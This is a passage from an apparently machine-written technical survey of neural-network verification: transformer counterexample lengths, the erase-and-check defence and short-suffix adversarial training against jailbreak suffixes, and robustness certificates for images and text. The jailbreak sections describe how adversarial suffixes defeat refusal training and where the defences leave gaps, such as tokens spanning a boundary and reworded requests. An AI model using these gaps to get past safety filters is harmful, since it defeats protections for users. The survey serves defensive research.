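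*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with unique hard attention, for which the shortest input that triggers a behaviour can be even longer. At each position, an attention head selects only the position with the highest score. It breaks ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost, depending on the head. The network has no positional information except that a head can be restricted to earlier or later positions.

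Their introductory example uses a counter with N = 4 binary digits. The network accepts only texts of this form:

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# ... 1111b#

Each block consists of a four-digit number, a letter and a separator. The numbers must run from 0000 to 1111 without a gap. The letters may vary, but a and c can only be next to b, and b can only be next to a or c.

The network can check all this by comparing neighbouring blocks. At each separator, an attention head selects the nearest separator to the left, and the network compares the numbers in front of these two separators. Adding one to a binary number changes its rightmost 0 to 1 and every 1 after it to 0, as in the step from 0011 to 0100. The network checks for exactly this change. Another head selects the previous letter so that the network can check the pair of letters. The network also checks that the first number is 0000 and the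 last is 1111.

A text that stops early or skips a number fails one of these checks, so every accepted text has all 16 blocks, or 96 tokens. With N digits, there are 2^N blocks of N + 2 tokens each, but the size of the network grows only polynomially with N. At N = 20, the shortest accepted text has about 23 million tokens. A system with a context window of a few hundred thousand tokens could not receive this text, so the network would accept nothing within that system.

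The construction gets from an exponential to a doubly exponential length by restarting the counter at zero after its last number. Each pass through the counter forms a row of 2^N blocks, and the text can have any number of rows. An attention head can select the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is the block in the same column of the previous row. The network can therefore enforce rules between rows as well as within them.

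With such rules, the text can record a computation, with one row for the contents of the computer's memory at each step. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a program that treats its whole memory as one binary number, starts at zero, and keeps adding one until every digit is 1. If the memory has 2^N digits, the program goes through 2^(2^N) numbers, and the text needs at least one row for each. For N = 9, the memory has 512 digits and the text needs more than 10^154 rows. Allowing for the details of the construction, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^(cN)) tokens for some constant c, while the network's size is polynomial in N.

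The same construction shows how hard it is to analyse these networks. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a network rejects every text, so its answer is the opposite of the answer to satisfiability. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the length of the description. This may be far less memory than the shortest accepted text would take up, but an algorithm need not store the whole text. In the counter example, it could keep just the latest row and work out the next one. Under standard assumptions, though, any algorithm for the problem takes doubly exponential time on some networks.

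These lengths can exceed the exponential limit for fixed-precision softmax transformers because the networks use a different kind of attention. The construction needs attention heads that always find the most recent matching block, however many other matches there are. If every head can select only earlier positions and takes the leftmost match instead, the problem is in NEXPTIME.

### Worst cases and trained networks

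A network's size therefore gives no useful limit on the length of its shortest counterexample. In the most general classes no computable limit exists, and in the more restricted ones the limit is too large to use. But researchers designed the networks in these proofs by hand so that even the shortest triggering input is long, and the proofs don't show that training produces such networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether transformers can learn such compact solutions, and suggest looking for types of transformer that can't contain large counters and may be easier to verify.

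Some evidence suggests that ordinary cases are much easier. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute. Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, yet on a set of benchmark tasks from earlier research, the tool found a program from examples and verified it in at most 300 seconds per task. These are short programs for tasks such as recognising balanced brackets, so the result is little evidence about a network with billions of weights.

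Henry and colleagues trained transformers on simple tasks, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and measured how long the training texts had to be for the network to also handle texts five times as long. More complex tasks required longer training texts, but the size of the network made little difference. The theoretical limit grows with the size of the network, so it is probably too pessimistic for trained networks.

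Trained networks sometimes fail only on longer inputs. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit numbers. In other experiments they cite, transformers trained on texts of up to 50 tokens still worked at 150 tokens, and some trained on up to 40 still worked at 500, but their performance eventually declined as the texts grew. A check limited to the training lengths could miss these failures, which appear at a few times the training length, far below the lengths in the hand-built examples.

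## Length of an added string: erase-and-check and short-suffix training

Testing every possible prompt becomes impractical at a length of about four tokens. A narrower check starts from a given request and tests what someone can achieve by adding tokens to it. The size of an instance is then the number of added tokens, and the request can have any length.

The length of an added string matters for safety because of adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but researchers have found suffixes of only 20 tokens that often defeat this training. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000^20, or about 10^90, suffixes of that length. That is too many to test one by one, but a simple defence covers all of them.

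### How erase-and-check works

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that examines each prompt before it reaches the model. It relies on a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or harmless. The filter can be a language model with suitable instructions or a much smaller classifier. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, the procedure takes these steps:

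1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder.
3. Keep deleting tokens from the end, running the filter each time, until d tokens are gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these texts.

Suppose someone adds a six-token suffix to a harmful request. Deleting the last six tokens leaves the original request. If the filter flags that request, the procedure flags the whole prompt, whatever the six added tokens were. The same holds for any suffix of at most d tokens, because one of the remainders is always the original request.

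With d = 20, the procedure makes at most 21 filter calls per prompt, which is enough to handle any of the 10^90 suffixes. To establish the guarantee for a particular request, a tester runs the filter only once, on the request alone. An adversary has 32,000 choices for each added token, but there is only one way to delete the last token of a text, so the number of checks doesn't depend on the vocabulary size.

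Erase-and-check enumerates the possible deletions, but it doesn't list the suffixes or analyse the network's weights. The guarantee applies to the procedure and filter together, while the language model behind them remains as vulnerable as before.

### Blocks and scattered tokens

An adversary may also add tokens in the middle of a request. The deletion argument still works if the procedure tries every place the additions could be, but this takes more filter calls. In the table, n is the length of the prompt including any additions.

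| Position of the added tokens | Filter calls grow as | Calls for a 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, up to d tokens | d | 21 for d = 20 |
| One block anywhere, up to d tokens | nd | 811 for d = 20 |
| k blocks, up to d tokens each | (nd)^k | at most about a million for k = 2, d = 20 |
| Scattered, up to d tokens in total | n^d | 20,876 for d = 3 |

The last figure is the number of ways to delete up to three tokens from a 50-token prompt. There is one way to delete none, 50 to delete one, 1,225 to delete two and 19,600 to delete three. These 20,876 calls cover about 6 × 10^17 different prompts that an adversary could make by adding three tokens to a 47-token request.

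For 20 scattered tokens, the procedure would need about 10^14 calls. At a million calls a second, a single prompt would take more than three years. Kumar and colleagues timed the procedure on short prompts, using DistilBERT, a small classifier, on one graphics processor. Checking for up to two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, checking for up to four took 4.59 seconds, and checking for up to six took 28 seconds.

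### Detection rates and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues first used Llama 2 as the filter, instructing it to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92 percent of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. By the deletion argument, erase-and-check therefore detects at least 92 percent of these requests after an adversary adds up to d tokens, for any value of d. Calculating this guarantee required no adversarial strings. The researchers also trained DistilBERT as a filter on 400 requests from the collection, and it flagged all 120 requests in a separate test set.

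The procedure rejects a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags even one of its shortened versions. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, it correctly accepted 97 percent of 520 safe prompts. With DistilBERT, it accepted 98 percent of 120 safe prompts.

False alarms become more likely as d grows. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand, and its errors are independent. Then 21 calls cause a false alarm for about 2 percent of safe prompts, and 20,876 calls cause one almost every time. But the remainders of one prompt resemble each other, so errors tend to coincide and the rate rises more slowly. Training also reduces false alarms. The researchers had trained DistilBERT to classify the remainders of safe prompts as safe, and with up to six scattered deletions it raised a false alarm on only one of the 120 safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such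 training, and its accuracy fell faster when the procedure had to look for a block anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues tested that case only up to d = 12.

For suffixes, a defender could drop the length limit. Deleting tokens one at a time from the end of a 1,000-token prompt produces only 1,000 remainders, so checking them all would cover suffixes of any length. But if errors are independent and occur at the rate above, about 63 percent of safe prompts this long would cause a false alarm. The published tests provide little evidence about such prompts because their safe prompts averaged only 15 tokens, so 20 deletions would remove all of a typical one.

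Erase-and-check's guarantee makes some false alarms unavoidable. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that adding 20 tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check still has to flag this prompt, because it flags every short continuation of a request that the filter recognises. It would therefore block a teacher who pastes in a dangerous request and asks why it is dangerous.

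### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only requests that the filter flags in their original form. For the 8 percent that Llama 2 missed, the procedure might still flag a remainder, but this isn't guaranteed. DistilBERT's perfect score is limited evidence of its reliability, because a filter that misses 2.5 percent of such requests would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging 120 in a row, and because the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal verification to filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and reported that every one of them let some harmful content through.

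Erase-and-check also does not cover changes to the request itself. If an adversary replaces a word, deleting text cannot restore the original, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited defences on six open models and found that the maximum number of deletions made no difference for prompts whose harmful content lies in the wording of the request.

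Tokenization can create another gap. The proof assumes that the prompt consists of the request's tokens followed by the added tokens. But if a user sends text, the tokenizer splits the request and the added string together, and one token can span the boundary between them. For example, if a request ends in "house" and someone adds "hold", the tokenizer may produce the single token "household". Deleting that token also removes the last word of the request, so no remainder equals the original. A defender could close this gap by deleting characters instead of tokens, but this would require more checks.

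### Guarantees based on majority votes

Many other defences run a filter on several altered copies of a prompt and go with the majority result. Kumar and colleagues compared majority voting with their own rule, using the same remainders for both. With d = 20, there are 21 texts to check. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of these texts still contain part of it, and the filter could judge all 11 harmless. A majority vote can therefore guarantee detection only for suffixes of up to 10 tokens, half of what erase-and-check covers. Erase-and-check can act on a single flag because it guarantees only that harmful prompts won't pass as safe, not that safe prompts will be accepted.

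Majority votes have an advantage when the adversary may replace tokens anywhere in the prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt. If the prompt has 50 tokens, each copy keeps five, and an adversary has changed three, about 72 percent of the copies contain none of the changed tokens, so the changes can affect at most 28 percent of the votes. A verdict that had more than 78 percent of the votes before the changes is sure to keep its majority.

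Cheng and colleagues' condition is too weak. In this example, it would accept any majority, even though a 60 percent majority could fall to 32 percent. This error affects the guarantee but not their experiments, in which the defence reduced the success rate of one type of attack on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. They also call the guarantee deterministic, but it relies on a random sample of copies, so it holds only with a stated confidence, typically 99.9 percent.

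Chen and colleagues replace tokens at random instead of hiding them. They could guarantee the verdict of a filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt, and that of one based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 replaced tokens within a padded region after the request. Both averages are much smaller than the 20 added tokens of erase-and-check, but the first result covers changes to the request, which erase-and-check does not. *AdaptDel* (2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) use random deletion to give guarantees for edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced tokens.

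A defence called SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and lets the model answer each one. Its original guarantee assumed that an adversarial prompt stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper therefore assumes only that such a prompt fails with high probability after that many changes, and estimates the probability from known attacks. Its guarantee depends on future adversarial strings behaving like the ones already studied, whereas erase-and-check assumes nothing about the added string except its length.

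### Training on short suffixes

Developers can also train the model itself to withstand suffixes, instead of placing a filter in front of it. In adversarial training, a search program generates suffixes that make the model comply with harmful requests, and the developers train the model to refuse the resulting prompts. This takes more computation when the suffixes are longer. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude that training on suffixes with a length of order √M is enough to defend against suffixes with a length of order M.

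The theoretical part concerns a much simpler network, a one-layer transformer with linear attention (attention without softmax). Its prompt consists of N worked examples, each a list of numbers with the correct answer, followed by a new list whose answer the network has to predict. The answers follow a linear rule that differs from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples. The adversary adds more examples after the first N and may shift the numbers in each by up to a fixed distance.

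Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average prediction error under the worst such shifts. If the network trains against L added examples and then faces T of them, the only part of the bound that depends on L and T is proportional to

N² × T² / L⁴.

If T rises from 100 to 400 and L rises from 10 to 20, this term stays the same. To keep it constant, the number of examples added in training therefore only has to grow with the square root of the number added at test time.

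The theorem describes how the bound scales, but the factor N² can make the bound large, so a small error isn't guaranteed. The theorem also assumes that the number of added examples is at most of order N, that training starts from weights of a special form, and that training runs for an unlimited time, minimising a simplified upper limit on the error. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extended the analysis to training that shifts the network's embeddings directly, which is faster than searching for tokens.

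None of this proves anything about a real language model, so Fu and colleagues also ran experiments on five open models from 2023 and 2024: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained copies of each model with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then tested the copies on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The model gave ten replies to each request, and the attack counted as a success if another model judged at least one of them harmful.

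When the same search method produced the training and test suffixes, the success rate rose with √T / L in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30 percent in every experiment, across test suffixes of up to 120 tokens and five methods of producing them. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. It made the models somewhat less useful, but their answers to ordinary questions remained about as good as those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

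A further experiment on the larger Vicuna-13B shows the effect of the training length most clearly. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded:

| Suffix length in the test | No adversarial training | Trained with 5 tokens | Trained with 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 94 | 19 | 9 |
| 20 | 99 | 30 | 11 |
| 40 | 96 | 53 | 6 |
| 60 | 98 | 55 | 6 |
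| 80 | 96 | 67 | 6 |
| 100 | 99 | 70 | 8 |
| 120 | 98 | 68 | 7 |

This is evidence that we can learn about long cases from short ones. If long suffixes exploited weaknesses that short ones don't, training on 20-token suffixes would do little against 120-token ones. The training apparently corrects a weakness that suffixes of both lengths exploit.

But a small scope can also mislead. A tester who tried only five-token suffixes on the model trained with five tokens would have measured a success rate of 11 percent and missed the 70 percent rate at 100 tokens. The small-scope hypothesis could still hold for this model in a weaker sense, since the five-token test revealed a problem but understated its severity.

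The good results for 20-token training don't show that the model resists every longer suffix. There are more than 10^540 strings of 120 tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary, and a search program can try only a tiny fraction of them. A success rate of 7 percent means that the program found a working suffix for 7 of the 100 requests, but one may also exist for the other 93. If erase-and-check's filter flags a request, the method also catches that request with any added suffix within the length limit, including suffixes that no current program would find, because the deletion argument applies to all of them.

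Averages for one search method are also a poor guide to other methods. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation with √T / L disappeared for a method that the training hadn't used. Fu and colleagues also tested a method that rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix. It succeeded on 84 percent of requests to Vicuna-7B before adversarial training, 42 percent after training with 20-token suffixes, and 55 percent after training with 50-token suffixes.

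## Perturbation radius in images: changing a few pixels or every pixel slightly

Erase-and-check covers every prompt that can be made by adding a short string to one harmful request. Researchers who check image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, similarly start from one picture and test whether the network gives the same answer for every picture within a certain distance of it. The size of an instance is then its distance from the original picture, and the limit on this distance is the perturbation radius.

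Two common measures of how much an image has changed are the L0 and L∞ ("L-infinity") distances. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, whatever their new values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, however many values change. A small radius in one distance doesn't imply a small radius in the other. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 distance of only 1 but the largest possible L∞ distance. Brightening a whole photograph by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 gives an L∞ distance of only 1/255, although every pixel changes.

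The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. In MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, each 28×28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and a changed pixel can take 255 new values.

| Changed pixels | Ways to choose them | Altered images | Time at a million images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 2 × 10^5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 307,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 5.5 hours |
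| 3 | 80 million | 1.3 × 10^15 | 42 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 2 million years |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 83 billion years |

Changing one pixel can produce about 200,000 different images, roughly the number of one-token prompts possible with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. As more pixels are changed or more tokens are added, enumerating every case becomes impractical at about the same number of pixels as tokens.

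The L∞ distance allows far more images. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. At a radius of 8/255, each number can move up to eight steps up or down, which gives it 17 possible values unless it is close to 0 or 255. That makes 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. Even at a radius of 1/255, there are about 10^1466. Yet checking tools routinely cover neighbourhoods of this size, including all the fractional values between the whole numbers.

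### Interval bounds

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x = 100 and y = 80, and each may change by up to 8. This allows 17 × 17 = 289 pairs of whole numbers. The first neuron computes 2x − y. Since x lies between 92 and 108 and y between 72 and 88, the smallest result is 2 × 92 − 88 = 96 and the largest is 2 × 108 − 72 = 144. These two calculations cover all 289 pairs. A third input would multiply the number of cases by 17 but add only one term to each calculation.

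For a whole network, a tool repeats this layer by layer, using the intervals from one layer as the inputs to the next. If the lowest possible score for the original category is still above the highest possible score for every other category, the network must give the same answer for every image within the radius. This proof is called a certificate.

Interval bounds can be too loose to prove that an answer stays the same. Suppose a second neuron copies x, so its value lies between 92 and 108. The network subtracts it from the first neuron, and a positive result means that the answer stays the same. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 96 − 108 = −12, so the proof fails. But this bound uses x = 92 in the first neuron and x = 108 in the second, and x can't have both values at once. The network computes (2x − y) − x = x − y, which is at least 92 − 88 = 4, so the answer stays the same for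 all 289 pairs.

Better tools avoid this error by expressing the bounds as formulas in the original inputs. They still lose some precision at the network's nonlinear steps. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's input interval includes both, the tool encloses ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. When the final bounds are inconclusive, the tool can use a method called branch and bound, which splits the problem into a case where the neuron's input is negative and a case where it is positive, then bounds each separately. Each further split can double the number of cases, so a full proof may take very long even though a single round of bounds takes little computation.

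### Network sizes and radii within reach

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition calls a task an instance, although one task usually covers a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years by combining linear bounds with branch and bound. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came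 second with 3,108.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. Its 18 tasks ranged from changing one pixel to changing every pixel slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. On two classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 80 percent of 200 tasks within 100 seconds each. The designers of those 200 tasks had removed images that a simple bounding method could prove safe.

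Transformers are harder to verify. The competition used two small ones with about 70,000 parameters, at a radius of only 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 tasks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. These tasks are a weak test of whether the proofs are correct, because their designers had removed images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other tasks for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Both transformers are more than a million times smaller than the larger gpt-oss model.

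A test of α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, shows the effect of the radius more clearly. The researchers had trained each network to be provably robust at the radius shown. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones.

| Images | Radius | Classified correctly | Correct and proved safe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
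| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A neighbourhood at 8/255 contains about 10^1600 times as many images as one at 2/255, yet fewer tasks ran out of time at 8/255. This is probably because training for a larger radius produces a network that is easier to bound, but that network also classifies far fewer photographs correctly. As with Alloy, the number of instances is a poor predictor of how hard the check is.

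The certificates also depend on the tools being correct. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no comparable test for a proof. One of its organisers' long-term goals is to have proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues note that many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers run the network with rounded numbers. An image very close to the boundary between two categories can therefore get a different answer in practice from the one the tool proved.

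### Covering designs for a few changed pixels

Interval bounds do not work directly for the L0 distance. If any five pixels may take any values, the interval for each pixel has to run from black to white. Together these intervals contain every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. A tool could instead choose one set of five pixels, let only those vary, and compute bounds for that set. This works, but the tool would have to repeat it for all 2.4 × 10^12 sets.

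A covering design reduces this number. It is a collection of larger sets chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. Take an image with seven pixels, of which any two may change. There are 21 pairs, but these seven triples cover them all:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

For example, pixels 4 and 7 are both in {4,5,7}. If the network's answer stays the same for any values of pixels 4, 5 and 7, it also stays the same when only 4 and 7 change, because those values include pixel 5's original one. Seven proofs about triples therefore replace 21 about pairs. But a proof about a triple may fail even though every pair in it is safe, because it has to cover changes to all three pixels at once. If the proof for {4,5,7} fails, the tool checks its three pairs separately.

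*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to real images with a tool called CoVerD. In one run, up to four pixels of an MNIST image could change. CoVerD covered the 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels with 292,561 larger sets, which averaged 34 pixels each. The bounds succeeded for 94 percent of a sample of 34-pixel sets. CoVerD replaced each failed set with smaller ones and made 659,326 bound calculations in all, which took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors.

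CoVerD could have used fewer, larger sets (137,561 sets of about 41 pixels each), but bounds for sets of that size succeeded only 66 percent of the time. It estimated that the extra repairs would make the run about a third longer.

CoVerD verified safe images 5.1 times as fast as its predecessor, Calzone, when five pixels could change. On a harder group of tests with five or six changed pixels, it finished 73 percent of them, each within five hours. It completed some six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

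When CoVerD computes bounds for a set of 34 pixels, it assumes that all 34 can change, although at most four may, so the bounds are looser than necessary. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) tightens them by taking the limit on the number of changes into account. In the paper's example, a neuron has the value 3.95, and changes to its three inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three inputs may change, the lower bound is −12. If only two may change, subtracting the two largest amounts gives a lower bound of −10.6. In the example's small network, the tighter bounds raise the lower bound on the final output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output is never negative.

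The convex hull in the title is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the permitted images. A linear formula has the same minimum over this shape as over the images, so using the shape in place of the images makes the bounds no looser. The same calculation can handle a sentence in which a limited number of words may be replaced. The calculation made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests. Without a covering design, however, the bounds were often too loose to prove an image safe even when only one pixel could change. For one CIFAR-10 network, the bounds alone proved none of the 61 images that an exact method had proved safe.

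### Results for up to six pixels

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Suppose five pixels may change and the bounds for all such images together are inconclusive. The paper's tool, FocusBranch, can check the images in which pixel 1 changes along with any four others, then those in which pixel 2 changes, and so on. If it can't prove the case for pixel 1 safe, it splits that case by choosing a second pixel that also changes. One proof for pixels 1 and 3 with any three others covers 79 million sets of five. The tool tries a sample of cases, then chooses between this method and a covering design, or combines them. If it reaches a single set of five pixels that it still can't prove safe, it passes that set to an exact solver.

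Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks. For 11 of them, which had between 384 and 4,504 neurons, they used 100 grey images each and allowed up to six changed pixels. The networks classified 1,058 of these 1,100 cases correctly. Before running FocusBranch, the researchers searched for counterexamples with an attack program and set aside the images for which it found one. Adding up their results for the 11 networks gives these totals:

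| Pixels that may change | Counterexample already known | Proved safe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

The time limit was 30 minutes per image on a server with four H100 graphics processors. At five pixels, successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and 151 seconds for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Of the 740 images with no known counterexample at five pixels, CoVerD proved 100 safe, CoVerD with the tighter bounds proved 375, and FocusBranch proved 641.

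The method still struggles with larger networks and colour images. Deng and colleagues tested these only for changes to three pixels, using ten images for each. FocusBranch proved eight of nine images safe for an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, taking 13 minutes on average. For a CIFAR-10 network, it proved four of the five images that had no known counterexample safe.

These totals look different from Alloy's record. In Donaldson's study of graphics languages, all the problems appeared in small examples, and searching further found no more. For these images, the number of failures shows no sign of levelling off. A check of up to three pixels would settle every case within that limit, but it would miss at least 294 images that fail when four, five or six pixels change.

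This is partly because the property makes sense only for small changes. If enough pixels change, a picture of a 3 becomes a picture of an 8, and the network's answer should change too. In Alloy, the designer usually wants the property to hold at every size and limits the scope only to make the search feasible. With images, the radius is part of the property, so someone has to decide how large a change the network should ignore.

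### Local and global scope

An Alloy check with a scope of five covers every arrangement of up to five objects, including ones nobody thought of. An image certificate has a local scope, because it covers only the neighbourhood of a chosen image. It shows only that the model's answer stays the same in that neighbourhood, so a label on the original image is needed to establish whether the answer is correct.

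Checking more images does little to close this gap. There are about 10^7398 possible 32×32 colour images, and certificates at 8/255 for 10,000 of them cover at most 10^3784. Most of the remaining images are meaningless noise, but ordinary photographs also lie outside the certified neighbourhoods. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by large amounts. One set of VNN-COMP tasks deals with camera movement directly, with example movements of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

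These checks would still be local with a larger radius. The size of an Alloy instance depends only on the instance, but the size of a failure here also depends on the original image, because the same altered image can be very close to one original and far from another.

Requiring the answer to stay the same around every possible image would not work either. If a network correctly classifies a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8, the first can be turned into the second one pixel at a time, in at most 784 steps. The answer has to change at some step, so two images that differ in a single pixel get different answers. Every classifier that can tell a 3 from an 8 therefore violates this global property, even at the smallest L0 radius.

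Global checks work for some networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers such as distance and speed. Its properties cover whole ranges of these inputs, with no reference example. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Another set of 12 tasks covers every state, within fixed limits, of control systems described by two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12. Engineers can state what a collision-avoidance network should advise for a range of distances and speeds, but nobody has a comparable description of every picture of a cat, so a property of an image classifier usually has to start from an example.

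## Perturbation radius in text: synonyms, edits and embeddings

An image certificate covers every picture within a certain distance of a given one. A similar certificate for text needs a definition of which sentences are close to each other, and text has no equivalent of brightening every pixel by one step. Researchers have tried three definitions: sentences that differ only in synonyms, sentences that differ in a few characters, and sentences that a network represents by similar lists of numbers. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, such as a network that labels film reviews positive or negative, and the property to be certified is that the label stays the same.

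### Replacing words with synonyms

If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, the sentence has 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, variants. A classifier that processed a million variants a second would take 116 years to check them all. Longer texts have far more variants. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word in IMDB film reviews. The median review had 10^31 variants, and one had 10^271.

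They covered all these variants with the interval bounds described above for images. A text classifier first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "good" at (3, 1), "fine" at (2, 2) and "great" at (4, 1). The smallest box around them runs from 2 to 4 in the first number and from 1 to 2 in the second. A 20-word sentence needs only 20 boxes, and the method computes bounds from them layer by layer. But the box also contains points like (4, 2) that don't correspond to any word, so a proof can fail even when every real variant is safe.

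A network with ordinary training labelled 89 percent of reviews correctly, but the bounds could certify only 0.1 percent. Jia and colleagues therefore trained a network to keep the bounds on its worst-case error low, starting with small boxes and gradually widening them. They could then certify 74.2 percent of 1,000 reviews in five seconds. A program that searched for harmful substitutions took over three hours and left 75.0 percent correctly labelled, so few reviews were neither certified nor mislabelled. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent.

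The search also gives some evidence about the small-scope hypothesis, if we measure size by the number of replaced words. In the network with ordinary training, some errors needed only a couple of replacements, but others needed many more, in one case 15. In the specially trained network, the search nearly always either succeeded with a couple of replacements or failed.

The certificate covers only substitutions from a list of synonyms. Jia and colleagues built the list from each word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that places antonyms far apart, and used a language model to reject substitutions that made the sentence much less likely. Nearly half of their 50,000 words had no neighbours, so the certificate doesn't cover changes to those words. It also excludes typing errors, added or deleted words, and paraphrases that change the sentence structure.

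The list can also allow replacements that change a sentence's meaning. One of the paper's own examples replaces "best" with "better". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

Similarity between words is not transitive, which makes it hard to avoid bounds by treating synonyms as a single word, much as Alloy treats interchangeable objects. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

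Their networks were also small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, an early transformer with about 110 million parameters, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Counting edited characters

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It needs no list of synonyms, and it covers typing errors.

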